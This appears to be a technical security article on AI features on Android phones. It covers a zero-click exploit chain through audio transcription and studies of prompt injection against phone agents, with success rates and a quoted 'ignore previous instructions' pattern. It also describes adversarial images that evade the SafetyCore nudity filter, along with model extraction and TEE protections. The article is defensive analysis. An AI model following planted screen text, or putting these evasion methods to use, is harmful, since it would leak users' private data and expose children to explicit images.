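An attacker who sends a message needs only a phone number, whereas the makers of a malicious game have to persuade someone to install it. AI features now process many messages before the phone's owner has seen them. Android's threat model classifies such attacks as T.D2 (untrusted content).

In January 2026, Project Zero (2026) published a complete attack of this kind on Google's Pixel 9. The team wrote it because vendors and other security specialists had doubted that anyone but the best-funded attackers could exploit such flaws on a modern Android phone.

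### An audio message that nobody opens

Google Messages transcribes audio attachments as they arrive, which requires decoding them, or turning the compressed files back into sound. On the Pixel 9, another process also decodes incoming audio, apparently to make messages searchable. Both use every decoder on the phone, including the Dolby Unified Decoder, which handles formats found mostly in films and television programmes. Android phones have no software for creating audio in these formats, so ordinary messages almost never contain it, but an attacker can send it deliberately.

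The decoder's flaw, CVE-2025-54957, was an arithmetic error. A Dolby file can contain blocks of extra data, each with a stated size, and the format sets no maximum. The decoder rounded the size up to a multiple of eight before it set aside memory for the block. If the size was large enough, rounding pushed it past the highest value the processor can store, and it wrapped around to almost zero. The decoder then set aside very little memory, so when it wrote the block, it also overwrote neighbouring data. Project Zero used this to run its own code inside the decoder.

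The attack targeted the audio decoder, not the transcription model, which only receives the decoder's output. Because transcription was automatic, the attack needed no action from the owner, not even opening the message. Security engineers call this a zero-click attack. Project Zero warns that AI features for searching and understanding messages tend to make such attacks easier, because they often decode media in advance. A vendor whose threat model covered only the model, its weights and the accelerator would have missed this attack, because it came through another company's audio library.

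### From the decoder to the camera

Android runs media decoders in a sandbox, a process with few rights, so Project Zero's code could not yet do much. However, the sandbox could open the driver for BigWave, a part of the Pixel 9's chip that speeds up video decoding. Project Zero's second post describes another use-after-free error, CVE-2025-36934, in that driver. If a job took more than 16 seconds, the driver stopped waiting and could free its record of the job while BigWave was still working on it. This led to control of the kernel, as with the accelerator drivers that malicious apps attack. In a demonstration, the team took a photo with the phone's camera and sent it to another computer.

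The decoder attack worked about once in 255 attempts, because Android places data at random positions in memory and the attacker has to guess some of them. A wrong guess crashed the decoder, but it restarted about three seconds later, so an attacker could keep trying. At that pace, 255 attempts would take about 13 minutes. An owner who saw hundreds of strange audio messages might become suspicious, but the attack could already have succeeded by then.

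### The work involved

According to Project Zero's third post, the team found the Dolby flaw in less than two days and the BigWave flaw in less than one. It had first spent about three weeks preparing to study the decoder and four weeks building a tool to analyse drivers, and can reuse much of that work. Exploiting the flaws took another eight person-weeks for the decoder and three for a basic version of the driver attack. A company that sells phone-hacking tools can easily fund this much work.

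The work would have taken longer, or failed, with defences that were missing or inactive on the Pixel 9.

| Defence | On the Pixel 9 | Elsewhere | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter on the requests a decoder can make to the kernel (seccomp) | Missing | In Android's public code and on Samsung's S24 | At least one more person-month of work |
| Placing the kernel at a random position in memory | Ineffective, because of a problem known since 2016 | Not compared | About six more weeks of work |
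| Automatic checks that the decoder stays within its memory | Missing | On the Macs and iPhones tested | Would probably have blocked the Dolby flaw |
| Hardware that detects many memory errors | Present, but off unless the owner chooses Advanced Protection | Apple has a similar feature on new devices | Would have made a driver attack less likely to succeed |

The automatic checks are the most valuable of these, because they stop the attack before any hostile code runs. Most phone makers receive Dolby's decoder as a finished program, so they cannot easily add the checks themselves, but they can ask Dolby to do so. They can also test before each release that the seccomp filter is active.

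### 193 days until Pixel phones were safe

Project Zero reported the decoder flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Samsung was the first phone maker to fix it, 139 days later, on 12 November. Google fixed it on Pixel phones on 5 January 2026, after 193 days. Google's Pixel team said it did not receive Dolby's patch until 8 October, 104 days after the report. By that account, Google took another 89 days to release the patch to owners. The flaw was public for the last 82 days before the Pixel fix.

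The BigWave fix took slightly longer, from 20 June to early January, although Google did not have to wait for an outside supplier to patch the decoder. Project Zero also found a flaw in the same driver that someone had already reported in February 2024. Google had not fixed it by June 2025, even though the fix only required swapping two lines of code.

Google's severity ratings help explain the delay. Android rated the decoder flaw moderate because an attacker who exploited it would still be inside the sandbox. It rated the driver flaw moderate because an attacker would first need to get into a process that could open the driver. Each rating relied on the other component being secure. Samsung rated the decoder flaw critical. Android later raised the driver flaw to high and changed its rules so that future flaws like the one in the decoder will count as critical. Dolby's notice described a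 crash or restart of the media player as the most common result. That is true of most serious memory errors, so it gives little indication of what an attacker can do with them.

Project Zero repeated the exercise on the Pixel 10 in a May 2026 post. The decoder attack needed only small changes to work on phones without the January update. The Pixel 10 has no BigWave driver, but the same developers had written a driver for its new video chip. Two researchers found a serious flaw in that driver within two hours, and Google fixed the flaw in 71 days.

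### Agents that read the screen

A phone agent is an AI system that operates apps on the user's behalf. It takes a screenshot, uses a model to choose what to tap or type, performs that action, and repeats until the task is finished. An attacker can mislead the model with text alone, without exploiting a memory error.

Suppose the woman asks an agent to send the skin app's result to her dermatologist. The malicious game on her phone cannot read the skin app's private folder. But if she has allowed the game to display content over other apps, it can draw almost transparent text on top of the result, telling the agent to send a copy to another address. She sees only her diagnosis. The agent's screenshot contains both texts, with no record of which app drew which. The model receives the screenshot along with her request and cannot reliably separate her instructions from the game's. The agent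 is then a confused deputy, because the game can use the agent's access to read and send a diagnosis that it could not read or send itself.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The researchers wrote a malicious app that did not need a rooted phone and tried each of seven attacks 20 times per agent. The agents run on a PC that controls the phone through Android's debugging connection, and several use a model on a server. A model on the phone would face the same problem, since it would read the same screen.

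| Attack | Agents affected, out of five | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Almost transparent text over the screen | 5 | The model read the text |
| Text in the hidden area behind the screen's rounded corners | 5 | The agent recognised the text |
| A fake login screen | 5 | The agent tried to enter the user's login details |
| Changing the screenshot before the model receives it | 4 | The model read the added text or recognised an added icon |
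| Intercepting text on its way to the phone's keyboard software | 3 | The app captured private text |
| Watching typed text through Android's accessibility features | 5 | The app captured private text |
| Hiding a command for the PC in text that the agent types | 4 | The PC opened its calculator |

Most of these attacks succeeded in all 20 attempts, and the lowest reported count was 18. However, the test of transparent text used a harmless sentence and checked only whether the model could read it, so it showed that models can see text that people can't, but not how often they act on it. In a separate demonstration, AppAgent did act on such text. The user had asked it to send a WeChat message, but hidden text made it wait. This gave the malicious app time to alter the next screenshot, and the altered screenshot made AppAgent type a command that ran on the PC.

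### How often agents follow planted instructions

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after reading such text. They hid harmful instructions in the ordinary content of 13 Android apps, including emails, web pages, social media posts and calendar entries, and in the output of tools the agents used. They gave six agents 142 harmless tasks. When an agent reached the planted text, it carried out at least part of the harmful instruction in 40.4% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the model.

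Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, although it was among the most capable of the six. MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating phones, had the lowest, but it failed to reach the planted text in 53 tasks. Chen and colleagues excluded those tasks from its rate, so the two rates cover different sets of tasks and do not show that the small model is safer.

These attacks need only a way to put text in front of the agent, not a malicious app. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes attacks that use only content any user of an app can post, such as comments. According to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*, Gemini on Android can read notifications, so any incoming message could contain an instruction. Some agents read the descriptions that apps provide for screen readers, and *Not an A11y* (2026) hides instructions there, where they never appear on the screen.

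An attacker can do much better by adapting a text to the agent than by using a fixed one. In *MobileProbe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tried ready-made texts from earlier studies, which worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.8% of cases and on GUI-Owl, a model with eight billion weights designed to run on devices, in 34.5%. They then used a system that rewrote each text according to the agent's reaction, with up to 15 rounds per task, and both models followed the attacker in 85.1% of cases. A real attacker who can get the same agent could rehearse in the same way on their own phone.

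The gap between 6.8% and 34.5% matters to vendors of on-device AI because a model small enough for a phone may be vulnerable to crude attacks that fail against a large one. The victim may also not notice the attack. When an attack on Gemini stole data or made an unauthorised change, Gemini still finished the user's task in 68.1% of cases, counting only tasks that it could normally complete.

### Why no patch can fix this completely

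Dolby's decoder must never write outside the memory it has set aside. That rule is easy to state, and a programmer can add a check that enforces it. Once the phone has the update, the malicious file no longer works. Some of the agents' weaknesses have similar fixes. MobA sends its screenshots straight to the PC instead of saving them in shared storage, so a malicious app has no file to change. Ordinary careful programming also prevents the attack that runs commands on the PC.

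There is no such rule for text, because an agent has to act on what it reads. If the woman asks it to do what her dermatologist's letter says, the instructions in the letter are part of the task. "Send the photo to this address" could come from the clinic or from a forged message, and the agent may not be able to tell which from the wording alone.

Chen and colleagues tried two defences on the model Qwen3.5. A warning to distrust content on the phone reduced the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0%. A stronger defence, which also scanned for hidden instructions and checked each action beforehand, reduced it only to 35.7%. The scanner worked well on obvious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but missed text that looked like normal app content. The defences also made the agent less useful. The number of cases in which it resisted the attack but failed to finish the user's task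 rose from 2 with no defence to 24 with the stronger one.

Google acknowledges the problem in its own products. 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome's agentic browsing security, protections* quotes the company calling it an "open challenge" for agents in web browsers. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that an app's content may contain instructions visible to the agent but not the user.

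### Which defences help

The sandbox around the decoder helped by forcing Project Zero to find another flaw, but it failed because it gave an audio decoder access to a driver for video hardware. An audio sandbox without that access would have blocked this route to the kernel, and owners would not have noticed any difference. An attacker might still find a flaw in something else the decoder can reach, so vendors should remove its access to everything it doesn't need.

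Automatic processing is worth limiting even if a vendor doesn't want to turn it off. Project Zero recommends keeping rarely used decoders, such as Dolby's, away from messages that the owner hasn't opened, which would barely affect owners. Turning off transcription altogether would also protect them from flaws in common decoders, but they would lose a useful feature and could still set off an attack by playing the message. A reasonable compromise is to transcribe messages from saved contacts automatically and wait for a tap on all others, though this wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over a contact's phone.

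The best protection for agents is to limit what they can do, because a limit enforced by the operating system works even when the model is fooled. AndroidGuys reports that Gemini can use only the apps that the user permits. An agent restricted to the skin app and email cannot empty a bank account, but it can still send the diagnosis to a stranger, since the woman's task requires both apps. The phone should therefore also take the dermatologist's address from her contacts and block email to any other address.

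Asking the user for confirmation works only if the attacker cannot influence when the request appears or what it contains. Zhang and colleagues point out that many agents rely on the model to recognise a sensitive action, and hidden text can make that action look routine. The operating system should therefore ask whenever an agent is about to pay, send or delete something, and show the actual recipient or amount instead of the agent's description. It should ask only about actions like these, because people who see constant requests tend to approve them without reading. AndroidGuys reports that Gemini asks before making a purchase, but Google's help page lists an order placed without the user's confirmation as a possible result of a hidden instruction.

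The skin app's developer can block screenshots of the result, much as Signal did on Windows to keep its messages out of Recall. An agent that relies on screenshots could then not read or leak the diagnosis, but it also could not send the result to the woman's dermatologist if she asked. Agents that use the text provided for screen readers might still be able to read the diagnosis.

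## The user as attacker: copying the model in Android SafetyCore

A hidden instruction can mislead an AI agent because the agent has to act on what it reads. A sender can similarly mislead an image filter by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Finding a change that works is much easier with a copy of the filter's model, and everyone whose phone runs the filter has one.

Android System SafetyCore is a service that other apps can use to check images for nudity on the phone itself. Google introduced it in November 2024, and Google Messages was the first app to use it. According to Google, Messages blurs a picture or video that may contain nudity and shows a warning. The recipient can view it anyway, block the sender's number or read advice. Messages also warns people who are about to send or forward a nude image.

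The warnings are off by default for adults and on for teenagers aged 13 to 17, who can turn them off. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a child with a parent-supervised account cannot turn them off, but the parent can. The filter therefore mainly protects children and teenagers, along with adults who have turned it on.

Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* says that neither the images nor the results are sent to Google, and links to public logs that outsiders can use to check the package. Google also acknowledges that the filter sometimes misses nudity and sometimes reports it where there is none. These help pages cover privacy and ordinary mistakes, but do not mention a sender who studies the model to cause mistakes.

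### Finding and copying the model

Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, reverse-engineered the service on a Pixel 6 running Android 15. All three work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they benefit when developers worry about copying. But their method uses freely available tools, and other researchers can repeat it.

The model was easy to find. Ordinary software reaches a phone as machine instructions, which are hard to interpret, but a model file has to be in a format the runtime can read. Developers use only a handful of runtimes, most of them open source, and each has a recognisable file format. The researchers searched the files SafetyCore had downloaded and recognised a TensorFlow Lite model by a short identifier near its start, without having to break any encryption.

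The researchers then had to work out how to use the model, which takes a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels and returns four numbers between 0 and 1. Some of the four numbers rose above 0.5 when they tried explicit images, but all four stayed below 0.5 for harmless ones. From this they learned what the model flagged, which they needed to know before they could make it fail on purpose.

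### Why small integers do not hide the weights

SafetyCore's file stores weights as small integers. Developers use this process, called quantisation, to save memory and speed up the calculation, since an 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the space of the usual 32-bit number. Quantisation can look like protection, because the file no longer contains the weights the developer trained, and the standard methods for attacking a model don't work directly on integers.

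The conversion uses two numbers, a scale *s* and a zero point *z*. For a weight *w*, the stored integer *q* and the recovered weight *w'* are:

```
q  = round(w / s + z), limited to the range -128 to 127
w' = s × (q - z)
```

Suppose a weight is 0.337, the scale is 0.02 and the zero point is 5. Dividing 0.337 by 0.02 gives 16.85, adding 5 gives 21.85, and rounding gives 22, so the file contains 22. To reverse this, an attacker subtracts 5 and multiplies by 0.02, which gives 0.34, an error of 0.003. With this scale, the error cannot exceed 0.01 unless the original weight was too large for the permitted range.

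The attacker can read the scale and the zero point from the model file, which includes them because the runtime requires them. The digits lost to rounding matter little, because the victim's phone also runs the rounded model, and that is the model the attacker wants to imitate. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt the SafetyCore model with decimal weights and saw no significant difference between its behaviour and that of the integer version.

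### Altering images in both directions

Training a model involves calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. These effects together are called the gradient, and training repeatedly uses them to adjust the weights and reduce the error. Someone who has the finished model can apply the same mathematics to a picture while keeping the weights fixed. They calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, then adjust the pixels to make the answer wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

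This works with invisible changes because a picture contains so many numbers. An image of SafetyCore's input size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the model gives a harmless picture a raw score of -0.75, which its last step converts to 0.32, below the 0.5 needed to blur it. A tiny change to one value might raise the raw score by only 0.00001, but if the attacker changes all 150,528 values in whichever direction helps, the score rises by about 1.5, to 0.75. The last step converts that to 0.68, and the filter blurs the picture. The scores in this example are invented, and real models respond less evenly, so attackers make many small adjustments and recalculate after each one. They also cap the total change to any pixel so that people don't notice it.

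Guyomard and colleagues altered three harmless pictures in this way and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and warned of possible nudity. They report that the same method also works in reverse, lowering an explicit picture's scores until Messages no longer blurs it, but for ethical reasons they do not show an example.

Three pictures prove that the attack is possible, but the paper gives no success rate for either direction. Its claim that an attacker can get past the filter with any image therefore goes further than the published evidence. The researchers also tested the attack under favourable conditions. They shrank the pictures to the model's input size before altering them, and saved them in a lossless format because JPEG compression would have removed part of the alteration. Recompressing every picture before checking it might stop some of these attacks,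 although an attacker who knew about that step could allow for it.

The researchers who copied the model also tried to reconstruct the kind of images Google had used to train it, but failed. They think the training images were probably too varied for the model to have learned a clear image of any one category.

### The victim has a different phone

The attacker here takes apart their own phone and never needs access to the victim's, whereas in most of the earlier cases the attacker wanted something from the victim's phone. According to Guyomard and colleagues, all Android devices share the same model. A picture that gets past the filter on the attacker's phone should therefore also get past it on a child's phone, if both have the same version.

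The attack harms the recipient. A child could open a message and see an explicit picture with no blurring or warning, while the parent believes the filter is working. The same could happen to an adult who turned on the warnings because of harassment. The opposite error, such as blurring a holiday photo, is less serious, though people who see many false warnings may start to tap through all of them.

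Huang and colleagues object in their 2026 survey that many attacks of this type are impractical, because having a copy of the model doesn't give the attacker control over what the victim's phone feeds into it. The objection is a good one for the skin app. The woman takes the photo herself, so a stranger who has found an alteration that works has no easy way to put it into her picture. The objection does not apply to SafetyCore, which checks pictures that other people send, because the sender controls every pixel.

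For now, an attacker has simpler options. When Guyomard and colleagues wrote their paper, only Google Messages used SafetyCore, so a sender could avoid the filter by persuading the child to switch apps. The sender could also persuade the child to tap through the warning. Switching apps may become less effective as more apps adopt the filter. Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) reports that a test version of Android contains code for using SafetyCore in the photo picker, the screen where people choose pictures to share in many apps. Google's *ContentSafetyManager* describes a planned interface that lets an app submit content and receive the answer "allowed", "warning" or "blocked". ilsoftware.it's *Android introduce la scansione locale delle immagini* points out that ordinary apps cannot yet rely on this interface, because its version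 number marks it as still in development.

If many apps relied on one model, a single successful alteration could work in all of them. False alarms would also matter more, since an app that receives "blocked" might refuse to send a harmless picture.

Google can replace the model, and altered pictures that fooled the old version may fail against the new one. But the update also reaches the attacker's phone, where the new model can be copied too. Google may find it hard to tell when the model needs updating, because SafetyCore does not report its results. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* proposes collecting encrypted statistics from many phones so that SafetyCore's developers can see only the totals. Totals could reveal a sudden rise in false alarms that users complain about, but a picture that fools the filter would be counted as harmless.

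### Copying from other apps

SafetyCore's unencrypted file was not unusual. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and Lu, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. Of these, 602, or 41%, did not protect their models at all. On Google Play, only 26% of such apps protected their models, compared with 66% in the largest Chinese store in the study. These figures are dated, since both the apps and the tools for building them have changed.

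An attacker can also use a copied model to identify the public model it was built from, and then use that public model to prepare the attack. When Huang and Chen (2022) did the work in *Smart App Attack*, there was no official way to convert a model in Google's format back to a version that could supply gradients. Their attack relied on the fact that many developers take a public model that already recognises everyday images and retrain part of it for their own task. Huang and Chen compared each app's model with public ones, layer by layer, to find its source. They then retrained the same public model to tell apart two of the app's categories, altered pictures to fool their own version, and tried those pictures on the app.

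The researchers started with 63,112 apps from Google Play and found 53 whose models came from public ones in this way. The attack succeeded on 38 of them, or 71.7%. It counted as successful if altered pictures from a chosen category fooled the app and people could not see the alteration. It failed on some apps because they had no readable list of categories, and on others because the researchers could not find enough images to train their own version for rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer.

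The 71.7% is a share of apps, and the share of pictures that worked varied a lot. Huang and Chen describe three apps that they tested with 50 pictures each:

| App | Pictures misclassified, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer recognition | 47 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 38 |
| Banknote recognition for blind people | 28 |

The skin cancer app classified an altered picture of a melanoma as healthy skin. In a more controlled test on photographs of flowers, the best version of the attack succeeded only 20% to 46% of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated the alterations. An attacker who rebuilds the actual model, as Guyomard and colleagues did, should succeed more often than one who works from a related model.

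### What encryption changes

If Google had encrypted the SafetyCore file, the researchers could not have recognised it by its format. But the runtime needs readable weights, so they could still have used analysis tools on their own phone to intercept the decrypted model as the runtime loaded it. Downloading the model for each use without saving it has the same weakness.

Sun and colleagues tested this on apps that did encrypt their models. Many were hard to test, some because they required a local phone number or a bank account before starting the AI feature. The researchers got the feature to run in 29 apps and recovered the decrypted model from 18. Their abstract gives the success rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and the sample leaves out apps in which the feature never ran. The copied models also appeared in other apps, 347 in total, because developers often buy the same model from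 the same supplier.

Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file again, but the researchers still found the readable models in memory. A malware detection app left its model readable but encrypted the description of the model's input data, which the researchers also intercepted.

However, encryption is highly effective against large-scale copying, according to *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024). A program can unpack thousands of apps and collect their unencrypted models automatically, but to copy an encrypted model, someone has to install the app, find the feature that uses the model and look for the model in memory, which takes skill and some luck. Developers can easily lose this advantage, for example by putting the decryption key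 inside the app. A copied model may also be of little use to someone who doesn't know what its inputs and outputs mean, although a few test images were enough to work this out for SafetyCore.

Developers can also scramble the model so that its structure and weights are misleading even in memory. Huang and colleagues' survey describes DynaMO, a tool that reduced the share of weights an attacker could recover from 98.76% to 52.52% but needed 28.1% more memory. Another tool, MMGuard, ties a model to one app so that it gives bad answers anywhere else. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. Both tools have the same basic limit as encryption, because the phone must still calculate the right answer and its owner can study how it does so. Hiding the calculation from the owner requires a TEE or similar hardware. Watermarks only help a developer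 prove afterwards that someone copied the model. Some attackers bypass the software and measure the chip's power use or radio emissions.

### Published files are public

Android's designers never promised to keep such files secret. Mayrhofer and colleagues regard publishing an app as consent for others to read its code and data. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

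SafetyCore's weights make a poor secret key because they are the same on every phone, and replacing them after a theft means training and testing a new model. A vendor could send different versions of the model to different phones, so that a picture altered to fool one version would be less likely to fool another. But Huang and Chen found that related models often fail on the same pictures, so the versions would have to differ considerably.

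Android protects the integrity of published files, which everyone may read but nobody should be able to change. The person who copied SafetyCore's model therefore cannot simply put a weakened version on a child's phone. A model that an app downloads later into its private folder is also hidden from other apps, but an owner who roots the phone can still read it.

Developers should test a filter against people who have its weights, since real attackers will have them. Training the model on altered pictures makes it harder to fool, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate on normal ones, and it cannot cover every possible alteration. A bank whose app checks that a live person is in front of the camera should not rely on the phone's answer alone, because a wrong answer could cost a lot of money. A messaging app could also blur all pictures from unknown senders on a child's phone, whatever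 the model decides. That rule has no weights to copy, and it would protect the child from strangers' pictures even if the filter failed completely.

### When a secret model is worth little

Many models are not worth encrypting, because anyone can get them elsewhere. Huang and Chen found 1,345 models in Google Play apps, and 1,120 (83%) were unmodified copies of Google's standard models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. Secrecy offers limited protection even for models that developers have adapted. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) used similar public models to attack ten real apps, and all ten attacks succeeded.

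This argument is strong for SafetyCore. Google doesn't sell the model, so it would lose few sales if someone copied it. An attacker without the file could still send altered pictures to their own phone and see which ones it blurs, or practise on another nudity detector. Encrypting the model would make attacks slower and less reliable, and might discourage people with little skill, but Google would still have to allow for someone getting an explicit picture past the filter.

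The argument is weaker when a company earns its income from a model. Sun and colleagues estimated that each of four commercial models, for tasks such as reading text and checking for a live face, cost between $226,000 and $454,000 to develop. A competitor who copies such a model avoids that expense, and there may be no public model good enough to use instead. Their larger estimates deserve less trust. They put the total loss for one shopping app at more than $19 million, but $18 million of that was what the app's developer would supposedly lose if criminals learned to fool the live-face check. They acknowledge that the estimates are subjective.

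The skin app falls between these cases. If its developer started from a public model, as happened with the app that Huang and Chen attacked, the model's structure is already public. The valuable part is what the model learned from labelled pictures of skin disease, which are expensive to collect. Encrypting the file is worthwhile if it is cheap, because it stops automatic copying and delays a determined competitor. But encryption doesn't help patients, who depend on how well the model handles bad or altered pictures, so a developer with a limited budget should improve that first.

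## Protecting a model from the phone's owner: secure hardware designs

Encrypting a model file only delays the phone's owner, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the decrypted weights out of the owner's reach. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the secure world, where the TEE runs, has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory on a typical phone and no access to the neural processing unit (NPU), and that earlier TEE designs for AI models have not been widely adopted.

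Two newer designs give a protected model both enough memory and an accelerator. TZ-LLM enlarges TrustZone's secure world while the model is in use. ASGARD runs the model in a virtual machine protected by a small hypervisor, much as a hypervisor protects Recall's data on Windows.

### TZ-LLM: loading the weights just in time

Wang and colleagues presented TZ-LLM at the EuroSys conference in April 2026. They assume the attacker is a curious user or a malicious app that controls the normal operating system and wants the model's weights. TZ-LLM still relies on that operating system to find free memory, read files and schedule the NPU, so the secure side verifies what it receives, for example by checking the loaded weights against a checksum.

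The first problem is memory. A model with eight billion 8-bit weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24. If the secure world kept 8 gigabytes permanently, the model could start at once but other apps would run short. If it released the memory after each answer, it would have to reload the weights for the next one.

On the researchers' test board, a simple version of this reloading took 11.6 seconds. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing the memory 4.2, reading the weights from storage 4.1 and decrypting them 0.9. Clearing is slow because TrustZone needs a single contiguous block of memory, so the operating system has to move other programs' data out of the way.

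TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by preparing some weights while the model is already using others. A language model works through its layers in a fixed order, so the system always knows which weights come next. For each part of the model:

1. The normal operating system clears a piece of memory right next to the region that is already protected.
2. It copies the encrypted weights from storage into that piece.
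3. The secure operating system extends its protection over the piece, and the weights are decrypted there.
4. The model calculates with these weights while the system prepares the next ones.

The normal operating system can read the memory during the second step, but the data there is encrypted. The main processor handles the clearing, the decrypting and part of the model's calculation, so these tasks compete for its time. TZ-LLM runs the calculation whenever it is ready, and otherwise prepares the weights the model will need soonest. It also saves a copy of the software in its started state, which avoids most of the 2.3 seconds.

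After an answer, TZ-LLM wipes and returns memory, working backwards from the last layers and returning more when other apps need more. This order keeps the remaining memory in one block. It also keeps the first layers loaded, so the next answer can start immediately while the rest of the model loads.

This saves memory only between answers. An eight-billion-weight model still occupies about 8 gigabytes while it generates an answer. The method also suits mixture-of-experts models less well, because they use only part of their weights for each word but TZ-LLM loads all of them.

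### TZ-LLM: lending the NPU to the secure world

The second problem is speed. Without an NPU, the eight-billion-weight model took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Permanently reserving the NPU for the secure world would stop the camera and other apps from using it. The two worlds could share it if each had its own full driver, but that would bring the large normal driver into the TEE, and switching the NPU between worlds would take 32 milliseconds each time.

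Wang and colleagues split the work instead. The full driver stays in the normal world, where it manages power and decides whose turn it is. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the TEE and only starts and finishes the protected jobs. The two drivers exchange the NPU like this:

1. The small driver adds an empty placeholder to the full driver's queue.
2. When the placeholder reaches the front, the full driver hands over the NPU.
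3. The small driver locks the normal world out of the NPU's controls and waits for any earlier job to finish.
4. It lets the NPU into the protected memory, checks that this is the job it expected, and runs it.
5. It shuts the NPU out of that memory again and hands it back.

The wait in the third step is essential because if the small driver opened the memory too early, a hostile job that was still running could copy the weights out. The NPU would then be a confused deputy, as it is when a malicious game uses it to read the skin app's photo.

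### How fast TZ-LLM runs

The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. They ran four models with 1.1 billion to 8 billion weights, and filled much of the remaining memory to make the test harder.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TrustZone version without the NPU | 76% to 91% shorter | 1% to 23% faster |
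| An unprotected model that loads its weights from storage | 5% to 28% longer | 1% to 5% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8% to 21% longer for long prompts, with an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for short chats | 1% to 5% slower |

The last row matters most to someone who chats with an assistant all day. Short prompts need little computation, so most of the loading can't overlap with it, and the user notices the wait unless some weights stay in memory. Other programs also ran up to 6.7% slower while the model was reading a prompt. These are good results for a prototype, but they come from a board, and a phone also has to save its battery and stay cool.

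### ASGARD: a virtual machine for the model

NPU drivers are usually written for Linux or Android and don't work in TrustZone's specialised operating systems. Moon and colleagues avoid rewriting them by running the model in a virtual machine with its own small copy of Linux and Rockchip's unmodified NPU driver. The hypervisor comes from pKVM, which Android already uses to protect virtual machines.

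The hypervisor controls the tables that set which memory Android and each hardware device can access. It takes control of these tables during secure boot, before an attacker can interfere. Android can still take memory or the NPU back from the virtual machine, but the hypervisor wipes the memory first. It also resets the NPU whenever control of it passes between Android and the virtual machine, so no weights remain inside.

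An entire Linux system is a lot of code to trust, so Moon and colleagues removed everything the model didn't need. This reduced the virtual machine from 28 to 17.4 megabytes. They added only about 2,200 lines of code to the hypervisor's original 12,000.

ASGARD also has to handle operations that the NPU doesn't support. Each time the NPU reaches one, it interrupts the main processor, and handling the interrupt requires leaving the virtual machine and re-entering it. ASGARD groups these operations so that one interrupt can serve several. For a small text-generating network, this cut the slowdown from 33.9% to 3.3%. One object-detection network ran 1.4% faster than its unprotected version because grouping reduced its interrupts from 13 to 2.

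An ordinary image-recognition network ran 2% slower with ASGARD, not counting the time needed to pass the picture and the result between Android and the virtual machine. The tests used a Rockchip RK3588S, which is closely related to TZ-LLM's chip, and the virtual machine had only 512 megabytes of memory. They therefore show that ASGARD suits a model like the skin app's, but they don't show how it would handle a language model of several gigabytes.

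| | TZ-LLM | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | TrustZone's secure world | A virtual machine in the normal world |
| Software it trusts | The secure operating system, the small NPU driver, the model's runtime and TrustZone's monitor | The hypervisor, all privileged software in the secure world, and the virtual machine with its full NPU driver |
| Software it distrusts | The normal operating system, its apps and other programs in the TEE | Android and its apps |
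| Attacks it excludes | Physical attacks on memory, side channels, attacks on the cryptography, denial of service | Physical attacks, side channels |

ASGARD has to trust the secure world because privileged software there can read all of the normal world's memory, including the hypervisor's. A flaw in TrustZone would therefore defeat both designs. TZ-LLM encrypts its model's key with a key from the TEE. On a phone with the MediaTek flaw that reveals the TEE's root secret, an owner could probably work out the TEE key on a laptop.

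### What accelerator TEEs commonly leave out

Both designs leave physical attacks out of their threat models, even though the attacker they are meant to stop is holding the device. *Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Junjie Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 designs for phones, computers and data centres and found that 30, including ASGARD, were exposed to physical attacks because some of the memory or connections lacked encryption. An owner with the right equipment could read the weights from cooled memory chips or tap the wires between the memory and the processor.

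Encrypting memory would help, but it would slow the model down. The reviewers simulated language models on an accelerator that encrypts memory in blocks of a different size from the main processor's. The extra work added 40% to 45% to the time spent generating text. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture can encrypt protected memory, and Moon and colleagues explain how ASGARD could use it.

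The accelerators used in these designs also often lack support for attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine and running approved software. Of the 44 accelerators, 34 had no such support, including ASGARD's. Without it, an attacker may be able to substitute a fake accelerator or load hostile firmware. Substitution is a greater danger in a data centre, where accelerators are separate cards, than in a phone, where the NPU is part of the main chip.

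Most designs also exclude denial of service from their threat models. That is reasonable when the goal is to keep the model secret, since an owner who stops the model from running doesn't learn its weights. It would be a poor choice for a car that relies on its model to detect pedestrians.

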